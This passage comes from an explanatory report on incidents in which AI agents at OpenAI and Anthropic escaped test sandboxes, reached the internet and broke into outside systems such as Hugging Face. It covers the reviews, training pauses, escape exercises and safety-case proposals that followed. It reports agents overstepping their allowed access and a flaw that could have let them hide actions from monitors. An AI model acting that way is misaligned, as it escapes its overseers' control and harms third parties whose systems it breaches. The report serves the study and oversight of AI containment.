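The agent had used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, so two months after the Hugging Face incident, this environment wasn't properly isolated either. An egress limit would have helped little, because a question to a chatbot is only a few bytes long.

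OpenAI has since built a central shutdown system called Control Room. According to 日本時事新聞, it stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if Control Room fails. This solves the technical part of the problem, but OpenAI still needs someone to order the shutdown when Control Room is working.

### Who reviewed the incidents

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That period was reasonable for studying how the agents behaved during the attack, but it left out the warning signs in May and the alert on July 19, which show how well OpenAI supervised the zone. OpenAI covered those events in its own report, with help from the security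 company CrowdStrike.

Anthropic was discussing a broader review that would give METR access to all the transcripts. It had already published a detailed account, in which it said that both it and Irregular could have done more to prevent the incidents.

METR and Redwood found more problems at OpenAI in a separate pilot review, published on October 22. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the incidents in the table are a small part of the total.

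### Pauses and the conditions for restarting

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused some AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

OpenAI paused work twice. In August, it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed research jobs individually before it let them resume. OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The monitoring added about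 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The second pause followed the September incident and lasted until October 1. During it, OpenAI rebuilt its training environment to work offline and had teams of its strongest models try to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and restarted training. It says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't mean that no route exists.

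These exercises are better evidence than the test before July, because the testers resembled the agents that the environment must contain. Still, OpenAI chose the testers, judged the results and decided when to restart. The next model may also be better at escaping than the ones that tested the boundary.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation. The outermost layer surrounds the whole group of machines. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work. During that work it can reach the internet and OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's good behavior.

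### Safety cases for containment

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a *safety case*. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic has adopted this definition, and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

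A checklist might ask whether a sandbox has a firewall. A safety case has to explain why the firewall and the other measures together are enough. The containment part could contain claims like these:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | A full list of connections; connection tests; escape attempts by strong models | A service missing from the list; a newly discovered flaw |
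| Agents on separate tasks can't communicate | Attempts to pass messages between sandboxes | A service that several sandboxes share |
| Staff would learn of an escape within minutes | Timed drills; records of which runs the monitors cover | A type of test without monitoring |
| Staff can and will stop the run | Timed shutdowns; past responses to alerts | A slow decision after a fast alert |

Before July, OpenAI could have offered evidence for the first claim but not the third. In September it had good evidence for the third claim, but the first and fourth claims failed.

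卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure OpenAI proposed. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new flaw might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter.

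The dissenting report and the automatic pause address failures from the summer, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and an auditor who finds a weak argument can't stop the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the Claude models also broke into their three targets during tests. A company could therefore follow a rule limited to training and still run such tests without a safety case.

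OpenAI calls safety cases "aspirational" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behavior. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement.

By December 1, OpenAI was calling for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they exceed agreed levels of AI ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not set the threshold or explained how a developer would pass. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Developing a common isolation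 test would be a good first task for that body, since Anthropic and Irregular could each have used one to check the other's assumptions.
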